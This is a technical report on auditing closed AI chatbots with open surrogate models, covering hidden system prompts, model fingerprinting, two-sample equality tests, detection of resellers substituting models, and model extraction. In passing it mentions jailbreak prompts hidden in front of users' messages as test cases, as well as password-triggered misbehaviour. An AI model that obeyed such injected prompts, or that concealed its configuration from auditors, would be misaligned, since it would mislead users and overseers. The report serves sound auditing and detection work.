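# Using Open Models as Stand-Ins to Audit Closed AI Systems

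## What a deployed AI system is made of and what outsiders can see

Auditing a closed AI system means working out why it behaves as it does without seeing inside it. Companies run most of the widely used chatbots on their own servers. They keep the underlying model private, add instructions that users rarely see, and screen some of the replies. Outside researchers, journalists and regulators can often only send messages and read the answers. One way to learn more is to experiment on a model that anyone can download and run, and use its behavior to reason about the closed system's.

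Suppose a chatbot starts to bring up one political subject in conversations about baseball scores and cake recipes. Someone at the company may have added a sentence to its hidden instructions, the model may have picked up the habit in training, or a search tool may keep returning posts about the subject, which the model repeats. Different people would be responsible in each case, but the transcripts could look much the same. An auditor who suspects the hidden instructions can guess their wording, give that guess to an open model and check whether that model brings up the same subject. If it does, the guess gains some support, though it is hard to tell how much.

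In this report, the *target* is the closed system and the *surrogate* is the model that stands in for it. In a *replay*, an auditor runs a suspected instruction on the surrogate and compares its outputs with the target's.

### The parts of a deployed system

The core of a deployed AI system is a language model, a very large set of numbers called *weights*. Given some text, a program uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats. Developers first set the weights by training on a great deal of text. In *post-training*, they adjust the same weights using example conversations and ratings of answers until the model behaves like an assistant. These adjustments are not stored separately, so if a developer trained a political slant into the model, there would be no written instruction for an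 auditor to find.

The *system prompt* is text that the operator places ahead of the user's message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes it as the top of a hierarchy of instructions, which means the model should follow it over a conflicting request from the user. The model's developer writes some of these instructions, a company that builds a product on the model may add its own, and some apps let users write a custom persona that ranks below both. Most developers keep their prompts confidential, and some instruct the model to refuse requests to reveal them. Neumann and colleagues grant that secrecy can legitimately protect proprietary work and make safeguards harder to get around. But users who cannot see the prompt may mistake its effects for traits of the model.

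Many systems also give the model text that neither the operator nor the user wrote, such as search results, stored documents or notes from earlier conversations. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, offers developers separate tools for searching the web and the social network X. When such tools are on, an answer can change overnight because the posts changed, even though the model and its instructions stayed the same.

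*Sampling settings* control how the program picks each token. A higher temperature makes it choose less likely tokens more often. The top_p setting limits the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Both affect how varied the answers are, so they matter when comparing two systems by their outputs.

*Filters* run outside the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers (smaller programs that sort text into categories) that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while the model is producing its answer. They can block a request or pause the answer for several seconds. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal, and a surrogate without the filter will not reproduce the block under any system prompt.

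Because of *routing*, the name a user sees may not refer to one fixed model. In a simple case that OpenAI documents, requests addressed to "gpt-5.6" go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. A company could also send easy questions to a cheaper model and hard ones to a better one, and an auditor's transcripts would then mix answers from both.

How much of this apparatus an auditor encounters depends on whether they use a consumer app or an API. A consumer app comes with the company's own system prompt, tools and filters. An API, the interface through which developers' programs send requests, lets the developer write a system prompt and choose the tools. Even an API usually doesn't expose quite the bare model. xAI's servers add some preset tokens to every request, so developers are billed for more tokens than they sent. When developers reach Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's,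 Anthropic's servers gather system messages from anywhere in the conversation and join them into one block at the front, according to the company's guide *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

The same model can also run under several companies' rules. Developers can rent Grok 4.7 and some earlier versions through another firm's cloud, according to Google's *xAI Grok models*. Microsoft requires customers who use Grok 4.20 on its cloud to add safety messages and a separate content filter. So an auditor who queries Grok through an API to study the Grok app is already using a stand-in that shares the app's name but has a different setup.

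### The inference and its assumptions

One line of notation covers all these parts. The system draws an output *y* from a probability distribution:

*y* ~ P(*y* | *x*; θ, *s*, *e*)

In this expression, *x* is the user's input, θ (theta) is the model's weights after post-training, *s* is the system prompt, and *e* is the rest of the configuration: retrieved text, tools, sampling settings, filters and routing. The rule for choosing a model is part of *e*, even though routing can change θ from one request to the next.

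An outsider chooses *x* and sees *y*, but doesn't know θ, *s* or *e*. A surrogate audit replaces θ with known weights θ′, and must also replace *e* with the auditor's own setup *e*′. The auditor then writes candidate prompts *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, collects outputs from P(*y* | *x*; θ′, *s*ᵢ, *e*′) for each one, and compares them with the target's answers to the same inputs. The auditor takes the candidate whose outputs are closest to the target's as the estimate of *s*.

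That last step needs four assumptions.

1. **The surrogate responds to prompts as the target does.** The two models need not write identical text. But the true prompt has to bring the surrogate's outputs closer to the target's than any rival prompt does. If the surrogate takes a mild hint as a command, or ignores an instruction the target obeys, the wrong candidate can win.
2. **The true prompt, or a close equivalent, is among the candidates.** A comparison of *k* prompts always produces a winner, even when all *k* are wrong. A good match on one political subject also says little about the rest of a prompt that may run to several pages.
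3. **Nothing else in the configuration causes the behavior.** Post-training or a search tool could make the chatbot raise its subject with no instruction at all. An auditor can still write an instruction that makes the surrogate do the same thing, and the replay will look like a success.
4. **The target did not change while the auditor observed it.** Operators can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI removed a line about politically incorrect claims from Grok's prompt on 9 July 2025 and added a similar one three days later. Models go away too: OpenAI announced shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for the API models it sold as the "chat-latest" versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. Answers gathered across such a change come from a mixture of configurations, and perhaps no single prompt reproduces the mixture.

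The second and third assumptions do the most damage when they fail, because the auditor can't detect the failure from the replay alone. If a candidate is missing, or the cause lies outside the prompt, the auditor can still get a close match and draw a false conclusion. A poor surrogate may be easier to notice because it may match badly everywhere.

### What can stand in for the target

The plausibility of the first assumption depends on where θ′ comes from. The best case is the same weights run elsewhere, which is possible when a company builds its product on a model that anyone can download, or when the target's developer also offers the model through an API. Then θ′ = θ, and differences in output come from the prompt, the rest of the configuration or chance. The auditor still has to establish that the weights are the same. A shared product name is weak evidence, but researchers have developed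 tests of model identity.

A sibling is a different model from the same family, such as a smaller version or an earlier release. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, two open models from Meta, are siblings. Siblings often share training data and methods, so an auditor can reasonably expect them to respond similarly to the same prompt, but a new round of post-training can change the behaviors being audited.

Many closed systems have no available sibling, so auditors use an unrelated open model instead. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, for example, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to study the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A prompt won't necessarily shift both models' answers in the same way, so auditors need to measure whether it does for the kind of behavior they are studying.

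The remaining option is to make a surrogate by training an open model on the target's own answers. The copy may imitate the target well, but θ, *s* and *e* all shaped those answers, so the copy's weights absorb some of the hidden prompt's effects. Adding a candidate prompt during replay may then apply the same instruction twice.

Whether a stand-in is good enough also depends on what the auditor wants to know, and people tend to conflate three questions. The first is which model is running, which concerns θ and can be investigated without any theory of the system prompt. The second is how the operator has configured it, which concerns *s* and *e* and is the question a replay addresses. The third is why the system gave a particular answer, meaning which parts of the input and the prompt made the difference, or what happened inside the model as it computed the reply. In the case of the political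 chatbot, an auditor could identify the model correctly, recover the prompt nearly word for word, and still not know why a question about cake led the chatbot to raise the subject when a question about bread did not.

### Levels of access

An auditor with the least access can only send messages and read the replies, so every measurement is based on counting replies. If the chatbot raises a particular subject in 2% of replies, a thousand queries give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points. Suppose one candidate prompt makes the surrogate raise the subject in 3% of a thousand replies. The gap between 2% and 3% is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, which is too small to rule the candidate out.

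Some APIs also return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens at each step. These are worth much more than their modest name suggests. The model computes a raw score for each token *t*, and the log-probability is that score minus a constant *C*, which depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary:

log P(*t*) = score(*t*) − *C*

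An auditor can't work out *C* from an API that lists only a few tokens. But as Chlenski and colleagues point out, *C* is the same for every token at that step, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. The difference, called the *log-odds*, equals the gap between the two raw scores. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and "No" 9%, the log-odds are log(0.90/0.09), or about 2.3. The auditor can get this number from one request, whereas estimating it from text alone would take hundreds of samples. Log-odds also reveal shifts too small to change the answer, which helps in measuring how strongly a prompt influences the model.

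An auditor who has a model's weights can compute the probability the model assigns to any text, and can observe and alter its internal calculations. Auditors have this access to an open surrogate but almost never to a closed target. Even with the target's weights, an auditor would not see the system prompt, the filters or the retrieved text, because these are not stored in the weights.

The dispute is over the middle level, which has been shrinking in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave log-probabilities, temperature and top_p out of their requests whenever a model's reasoning (the working it does before it answers) is on. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those models provide none of the three. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which lifts the restriction.

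Reports conflict on whether OpenAI's previous generation, the GPT-5 family, exposes log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues left the family out of their experiments because, they said, it does not. But in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers report getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning off. Requests for two or more alternatives per token mostly ended in a server error, except on GPT-5.1. This makes it harder to calculate log-odds, which require log-probabilities for two tokens.

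Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns the field empty. For Claude 4.7 and later, it also rejects any temperature below 1, so an auditor can't reduce the randomness to see the model's most likely answer and has to sample repeatedly instead. Grok models from version 4.20 on also appear to ignore log-probability requests.

Google stopped returning log-probabilities from its newest Gemini models within about a year of announcing them. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced the feature in July 2025 and presented it as a view into the model's choices. Later J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum why the newest models no longer returned log-probabilities, and was told that this was intended and applied to all the 3.x models. J_Kvt could still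 get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, found that they had stopped on 2.5 as well. The developer who started that thread had used them on Gemini 3 and 3.1 without trouble until the day the requests began to fail.

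## Finding out which model is behind a service

The best stand-in for a closed system is the model it runs, so an audit starts by identifying that model. Operators sometimes disclose it. When they don't, or when an auditor has reason to doubt them, the evidence usually has to come from the system's replies.

### Asking the model

Asking a chatbot for its name is an unreliable way to identify the model behind it, because the model generates the answer from patterns in its training text and from its system prompt. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) put such questions to dozens of models. Only a few gave a correct name, and usually just the family's, without the version or size. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind. Such wrong answers usually occur because developers train their models on text generated by other companies'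 models, most often OpenAI's, and that text contains the wrong name.

Newer models also misidentify themselves. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. Operators can also write any name into the system prompt. When Tian added a prompt like one a dishonest reseller might use, every substitute identified itself as the model it had replaced.

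Even a truthful answer can mislead if it fits many models. In March 2026 an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many companies' models. Its answers to Reuters, reported in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, described it as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, and developers speculated that it was DeepSeek's unreleased V4. A week after it appeared, Xiaomi, another Chinese company, said that Hunter Alpha was an early build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*.

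### Classifiers trained on ordinary text

Models also differ in how they write, and a classifier can learn the differences. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 replies from each. They used 10,000 of each model's replies to train a network to identify which of the five models wrote a reply. On the remaining replies, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

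Much of the evidence for which model wrote a reply is in its vocabulary. GPT-4o favored "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". A classifier still identified the model 88.9% of the time when the words of each reply were in random order. The content also helps identify the model. Accuracy was 91.4% after another model paraphrased the replies, and still 58.1% when the replies were reduced to one-paragraph summaries.

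A fingerprint is useful in an audit only if it works when the auditor can't see how the model is configured. Sampling settings seem to be a minor problem. When Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart two sampling methods applied to one model, the best reached about 60% accuracy, where guessing gets 50%. Instructions also had a modest effect. Accuracy in telling four open models apart fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models were asked for short answers, and to 91.4% when they were asked for plain text. A system prompt that gives the chatbot a strong persona could change its wording much more than these mild instructions did.

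The method is less accurate at distinguishing models within the same family. Across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, its accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. An auditor might therefore identify the family with some confidence but still pick the wrong model within it.

A bigger problem is that the classifier always outputs a name from its list, even when the right model isn't on it. Sun and colleagues removed Grok from the training data, added an open model called Phi-4, and ran the classifier on Grok's replies. It labeled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT. An auditor without Grok on the list would have seen a strong but false match to ChatGPT, just as a replay still picks a best match when the true prompt is missing from the candidates.

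### Short sets of probing questions

An auditor who can choose the questions needs far fewer replies than a classifier that works on ordinary text. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers in much the same way under any system prompt or sampling settings. Harmful requests work well because models word their refusals differently and tend to refuse regardless of the system prompt. "Who created you?" is also useful, because a wrong answer can be as distinctive as a right one.

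Pasquini and colleagues used a simple search to choose eight questions that worked well together from about 50 such questions. The auditor sends all eight, converts each question and reply into numbers, and feeds these to a small network. One version of the network outputs one of 42 model names. Another outputs a list of 384 numbers, which the auditor compares with stored fingerprints, so adding a new model needs no retraining. The researchers trained both versions on simulated applications with many different system prompts, sampling settings and retrieval systems. The first version was right more than 95% of the time, but this figure comes from their own simulations, not commercial products.

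The method is much worse at tracing a modified model to its parent than at recognizing a known model under a new prompt. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a reproduction of the stored-fingerprint version that ranked the right parent first for only 5 of 22 suspect models and in the top three for 11.

Other probes exploit the fact that language models are bad at being random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time in 30 tries, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, combined ten tasks of this kind (numbers, colors, cities, a coin flip) with four languages and put them to 165 models through OpenRouter. The whole collection cost $34.44. For each task and language, Bruckner compared two models' answer distributions *p* and *q* by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

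JSD(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − (H(*p*) + H(*q*))/2

H is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out the answers are. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The distance between two models is the average divergence over all 40 combinations.

An auditor can check a claim about which model a service uses by measuring the model's distance from a trusted copy and accepting the claim if the distance is below a threshold. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, Bruckner wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. This is good enough for checking one named model but less good for a search, because about 12 of 164 wrong models would pass on average. Bruckner also guessed each model's family from the nearest other model and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

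The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the distance between Palmyra X5 and the open model Qwen3-235B was 0.141. The typical distance is 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models, so the two are indistinguishable by this measure. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, makes no accusation, and did not notify vendors before publishing.

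Random-number probes can also detect the routing of some requests to a different model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, write the mixture as

*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*

where *P* is the advertised model's output distribution, *R* the substitute's, and ε the fraction of requests that the substitute handles. Their method, IRIS, trains a classifier on random strings from known models and then counts the replies that look unlike the advertised model. Suppose 5% of genuine replies look that way, 65% of the substitute's do, and the auditor observes 23%. Then ε is (23 − 5)/(65 − 5), or 0.3.

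When the substitute was in their library, Zhang and colleagues recovered ε to within 0.04. They detected a 30% mixture 85% of the time, with a 1.7% false positive rate, but only for pairs of models they had already found distinguishable enough. They also cite a survey of shadow APIs (unofficial resellers of model access) in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed a fingerprint check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

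Models that always reason before answering complicate these probes, because the visible answer may depend on reasoning that the auditor can't see. Bruckner left such models out, a rule that would now exclude GPT-6.1 Sol. Probes can still work on them, however. Tian included GPT-6.1 Sol in a set of random-number tests and detected every substitute.

### Testing against a reference model

If the auditor already has a candidate model and can run a trusted copy of it, they can use a two-sample test to check whether the service and the copy produce the same outputs. The null hypothesis is that they do, and the auditor rejects it if the observed difference would be improbable if the hypothesis were true. The *power* of a test is its chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when the systems differ.

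Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set it up this way. Let π be a distribution over prompts, *P* the reference model and *Q* the service. The null hypothesis is

H₀: π(*x*)*P*(*y* | *x*) = π(*x*)*Q*(*y* | *x*)

for every prompt *x* and completion *y*. The auditor samples completions from both systems and estimates their maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′) within *P*] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′) within *Q*] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *y*′) between *P* and *Q*]

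The function *k* is a *kernel*, a measure of similarity, and the test applies it only to completions of the same prompt. If completions from one system resemble each other more than they resemble the other system's, the MMD is large. To estimate how large the MMD could get by chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the completions between the two groups and recompute it each time.

Gao and colleagues chose a very simple kernel, which counts the positions at which two strings match. "Cat" and "car" match at two. More elaborate kernels can in principle detect any difference, but they need many more samples. With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, the simple kernel had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of a model. In a separate comparison of 13 models, it detected every swap of one model for another except within the Llama family, where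 power was about 75%.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

The rank-based uniformity test makes more use of the reference model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, begin with an equivalent null hypothesis, that the target and the reference have the same output distribution for every prompt. For each of *n* prompts, the auditor takes one reply from the target and *m* from the reference, and gives each reply a score. The score depends on where each of the reply's tokens stood in the reference model's ordering from likeliest to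 least likely: it is the average of the logarithms of those positions. The target's reply to prompt *i* then gets a rank among the reference replies:

*r*ᵢ = (1/*m*) × (number of reference scores below *s*ᵢ + *U*ᵢ × number equal to *s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the target's score, and *U*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the target's score beats 93 of 100 reference scores with no ties, the rank is 0.93. When the two systems are the same, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the target often picks tokens that the reference considers unlikely, they pile up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from evenness, with the ranks sorted from lowest to highest:

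ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

The test needs only one reply per prompt from the service, and the prompts can be ordinary user messages, so a provider would find the audit hard to spot. But it works only for open models, because the auditor must be able to run the claimed model and see its token probabilities. Zhu and colleagues tested a few commercial services and found clear deviations in Llama 3.2 3B as served by Nebius and Novita. The test rejected the hypothesis that the served model matched the claimed one in 96% and 99% of trials, respectively.

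### What else can cause a rejection

Both tests compare whole systems, so the null hypothesis can be false even when the auditor has the right model. Many providers *quantize* a model (store its weights with fewer digits to save memory), which changes the outputs slightly. A server may also use a different chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's, so the model receives different text and may answer differently.

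A trivial formatting difference can cause a test to reject equality. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on a service run by Hugging Face, the MMD test rejected equality in every trial, while their own test rejected it in only 19%. They traced the disagreement to a single space that the service left out at the start of each reply. The MMD test's kernel compares strings position by position, so one missing character shifts everything after it. Once they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

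Differences like these are common among services that appear honest. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and could tell the two providers apart in 14 of them, because of quantization and differences in the low-level code that runs the model. In Bruckner's data, the distance between GPT-4 from Microsoft's cloud and GPT-4 from OpenAI was 0.392, a little below the typical distance between different models.

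For a surrogate audit, the system prompt is the most awkward of these causes. Zhu and colleagues hid jailbreaking prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules, in front of users' messages. Their test detected these with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90 as the share of affected replies ranged from none to all. That is useful to a customer checking whether a reseller has tampered with a model. But a consumer chatbot almost certainly has a hidden prompt that the reference model lacks, so the test could reject the correct model because of the prompt the auditor hopes to study.

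Two models can differ even when the test fails to reject the hypothesis that they are the same. The test's average power to detect 8-bit quantized versions of Gemma and Mistral was about 0.05, no better than its false-positive rate. This hardly matters for most audits, since a surrogate that close to the target should serve well.

### How a conversation changes the fingerprint

The methods described so far usually compare the target with a reference from new conversations. Tian studies relays, which resell access to expensive models, and shows that this comparison can fail badly in long conversations. A dishonest relay could send the first four turns of a conversation to the model the customer is paying for and the rest to a cheaper one. Later turns cost more because the customer's program resends the whole conversation with each message, so this trick saves 52–61% of the bill in eight-turn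 conversations.

It also hides the substitute. Tian trained a classifier to tell 11 models apart and set a threshold meant to flag 5% of genuine replies. The table shows the share of substitute replies the classifier flagged in three cases: the substitute wrote the whole conversation, the substitute took over after turn four, and the substitute took over but the classifier had also been trained on such handoffs.

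| Paid-for model → substitute | Own conversation | After handoff | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 → DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 → Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 → MiniMax M3 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol → DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol → GPT-6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol → MiniMax M3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

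The classifier never trained on MiniMax M3's replies, and when Sonnet was the paid-for model, retraining did not help the classifier detect M3. Retraining therefore mostly helps an auditor who already knows which substitute to expect. The loss also depends on the model being imitated, and it was much smaller for two of the three substitutes for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The substitute picks up the style of the earlier turns. Across ten pairs of models, the handoff raised the classifier's log-odds for the earlier author by 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than 600. Tian then changed the history but kept the latest question the same. Much of the shift disappeared when another model paraphrased the earlier turns, and the substitute's replies moved toward a third model when that model rewrote the turns in its own style. Direct copying doesn't explain this, because only 1.3% of DeepSeek's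 eight-word sequences occurred in the history, and masking them made no difference. The effect remained six turns after the handoff.

Random-number questions exposed every substitute despite the disguise, both before and after a handoff. But a long conversation history also changes the genuine model's answers. In new conversations, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave 3 as its random digit 94% of the time. In long conversations, it gave 7 in 77% of cases. With a threshold set on new conversations, the questions wrongly flagged the genuine Gemma as a substitute in every long session and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them.

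The MMD test did even worse. Tian ran it on nine models, comparing each model's answers in long conversations with its answers in new ones. The test found a difference in 55% to 100% of repetitions, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 11% when both sets of answers came from new conversations.

### Comparing replies to the same history

Tian's remedy is to give the reference model the same conversation. In the test, called LINEUP, the auditor takes the real history up to some turn *t*, sends it to the official version of the claimed model *m* times, and collects *m* reference replies. A score function *s*, such as the classifier's log-odds for the claimed model, rates these and the service's reply *y*. The rank of *y* is

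*u*ₜ = (1/(*m* + 1)) × (number of reference scores below *s*(*y*) + *V* × (number equal to *s*(*y*) + 1))

where *V* is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service is honest, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution as the references. Every position in the ordering is then equally likely, and *u*ₜ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the score function. A small *u*ₜ means that the reply looks less like the claimed model than the model's own replies do.

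A single turn gives weak evidence. With four references, even a reply that scores below all of them gets *u*ₜ = *V*/5, which is under 0.05 only a quarter of the time. The auditor therefore combines *k* turns with Fisher's statistic, −2 Σ log *u*ₜ, and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. For four turns and a 5% error rate, the cutoff is about 15.5. The statistic averages 8 for an honest service and about 21 for one whose reply scores below all the references every time.

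Tian tried this on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with four references at each of four turns. LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and detected 81% of sessions where another model had been substituted. Detection ranged from 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol to 97% when Luna or DeepSeek did. The 16 extra calls cost about $0.45 per session for Sonnet. A fixed threshold on the classifier's scores did nearly as well in a later comparison on the same sessions (77% against 82%). However, it had to be calibrated on recent honest sessions with the same setup, which auditors rarely have.

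Tian recommends collecting the references and the replies within the same minute. In an earlier run, Tian collected the references two to four days after the replies, and LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. That run also used a different reasoning setting, so the delay may not fully explain the rejections.

Which changes the test detects depends on how it scores replies. In trials on open models, classifier scores were mostly unaffected by a changed temperature, an added system prompt or lower-precision weights. When Tian instead scored replies by their probability under the claimed model, changing the temperature led to rejection in every session. The classifier is therefore the better choice for an auditor who wants to know which model is running but doesn't yet know its system prompt.

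This matters even when no reseller is involved. Suppose an auditor has a user's long transcript in which a chatbot keeps returning to one political subject. If the auditor sends only the last question to a surrogate, the style may differ because the surrogate didn't see the earlier turns. Sending the full transcript fixes that, but it also makes the surrogate's style more like the target's, so some of the resemblance will come from the transcript.

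### Shared weights and shared training text

A fingerprint can also match because two models learned from the same text. Sun and colleagues trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on one collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two families apart 96.5% of the time before this training, but only 59.8% afterwards, where guessing gets 50%. They also trained two copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's replies and one on Gemma's. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time, even though they started from identical weights. So a company that trains its model on a rival's outputs, which is also a way of copying a model, can make the two models harder to tell apart.

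Post-training can also hide a model's ancestry. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models on Llama 3.3, but in Bruckner's data it was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. An auditor who relied on that fingerprint would choose a surrogate from the wrong family.

Perhaps the clearest recent case of outsiders identifying an undisclosed base model didn't require a fingerprint. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, released a model called Composer 2. A developer known as Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a server on their own machine and found a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to VentureBeat. Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and a co-founder called the failure to disclose it a mistake.

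Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, the confirmed base of Composer 2, and use it as a surrogate, but it will lack whatever Cursor's own training added. Cursor's Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the base model, eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The rest went into Cursor's training, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes as more pretraining on code followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success.

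A match supports a claim about identity or lineage, such as "Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5", but provides almost no information about hidden instructions. Pasquini and colleagues trained their network to output the same name for a model under many different system prompts, so two chatbots with opposite instructions should get the same result. Two-sample tests are sensitive to the prompt, but a rejection looks the same whether the cause is a political instruction or a lower-precision number format.

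## Building a surrogate by copying the target's answers

An auditor who can't get the target's weights can train a substitute on its answers. Researchers call this *model extraction*, or model stealing when the aim is to take a company's product. The auditor sends the target a large set of queries, records the answers, trains an open model to reproduce them, and then measures how often the copy agrees with the target on queries left out of training. Sometimes the queries don't even need to come from the target's field. Zhuang (2025), in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, copied medical imaging models with altered everyday pictures instead of medical ones.

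### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate two things that people might mean by a good copy. *Accuracy* is how often the copy gives the right answer. *Fidelity* is how often it gives the target's answer, including when the target is wrong:

accuracy = Pr[copy(*x*) = correct answer to *x*]

fidelity = Pr[copy(*x*) agrees with target(*x*)]

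Making a copy accurate conflicts with making it faithful to the target whenever the target makes mistakes. Someone who wants a cheap rival product needs accuracy, but an auditor needs fidelity, because the mistakes are usually what the audit is about. For example, if a chatbot brings politics into cake recipes, an auditor can't study that behavior using a copy that just gives a good recipe, even though the copy is a better assistant.

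A fidelity score also depends on which queries the auditor tests and what counts as agreement. Jagielski and colleagues counted two image classifiers as agreeing if they chose the same label. Chatbot replies differ in wording even when one model answers the same question twice, so an auditor has to compare some feature of the replies, such as whether they mention the political subject.

Suppose the target mentions its subject in 100 of 10,000 test replies, and the copy matches it on whether the subject is mentioned 98% of the time. The 200 disagreements could include all 100 of the target's mentions, plus 100 replies in which only the copy mentioned the subject. The copy would then have missed every case of the behavior it was meant to reproduce. A copy that never mentioned the subject would match the target more often, 99% of the time.

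The auditor should measure agreement separately on the queries where the target shows the behavior. If the copy also shows it on 90 of 100 such queries, estimated agreement is 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. But if the target shows the behavior on only 1% of queries, finding 100 cases takes about 10,000 queries, unless the auditor can guess which questions trigger it.

Rarer behaviors may never appear in the training set. If the target does something in one reply out of 10,000, there is a 67% chance that 4,000 recorded answers contain no example of it. Jagielski and colleagues prove that in the worst case, choosing queries cleverly doesn't help either. They construct small networks that output zero except in one tiny region of the possible inputs. If each input can take *p* values, a network with 3*k* units in its hidden layer can output a nonzero value on only a fraction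 1/*p*ᵏ of the inputs, and finding that region can take about *p*ᵏ queries. For pixels with 256 possible values and *k* = 10, that is roughly 10²⁴ queries. A chatbot that misbehaves only when it sees a particular password would pose much the same problem.

### Agreement on test data and elsewhere

A copy can agree with its target on most ordinary inputs after training on few of the target's answers. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that reads house numbers in photographs, using 250 of its answers and many unlabeled pictures. The copy agreed with the original on 96.4% of test images. The original had learned from 73,257 labeled images.

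Getting close to 100% agreement is much harder, because training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and graphics chips introduce small variations. To measure the effect, the researchers repeatedly trained copies of a clothing classifier on the same answers. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images altered to fool the classifier, and 60.2% on random noise. When they fixed the random choices they could control, agreement rose only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%.

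D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently elsewhere. The test score then gives no reason to prefer one of these models, even though they may disagree on the inputs an auditor cares about.

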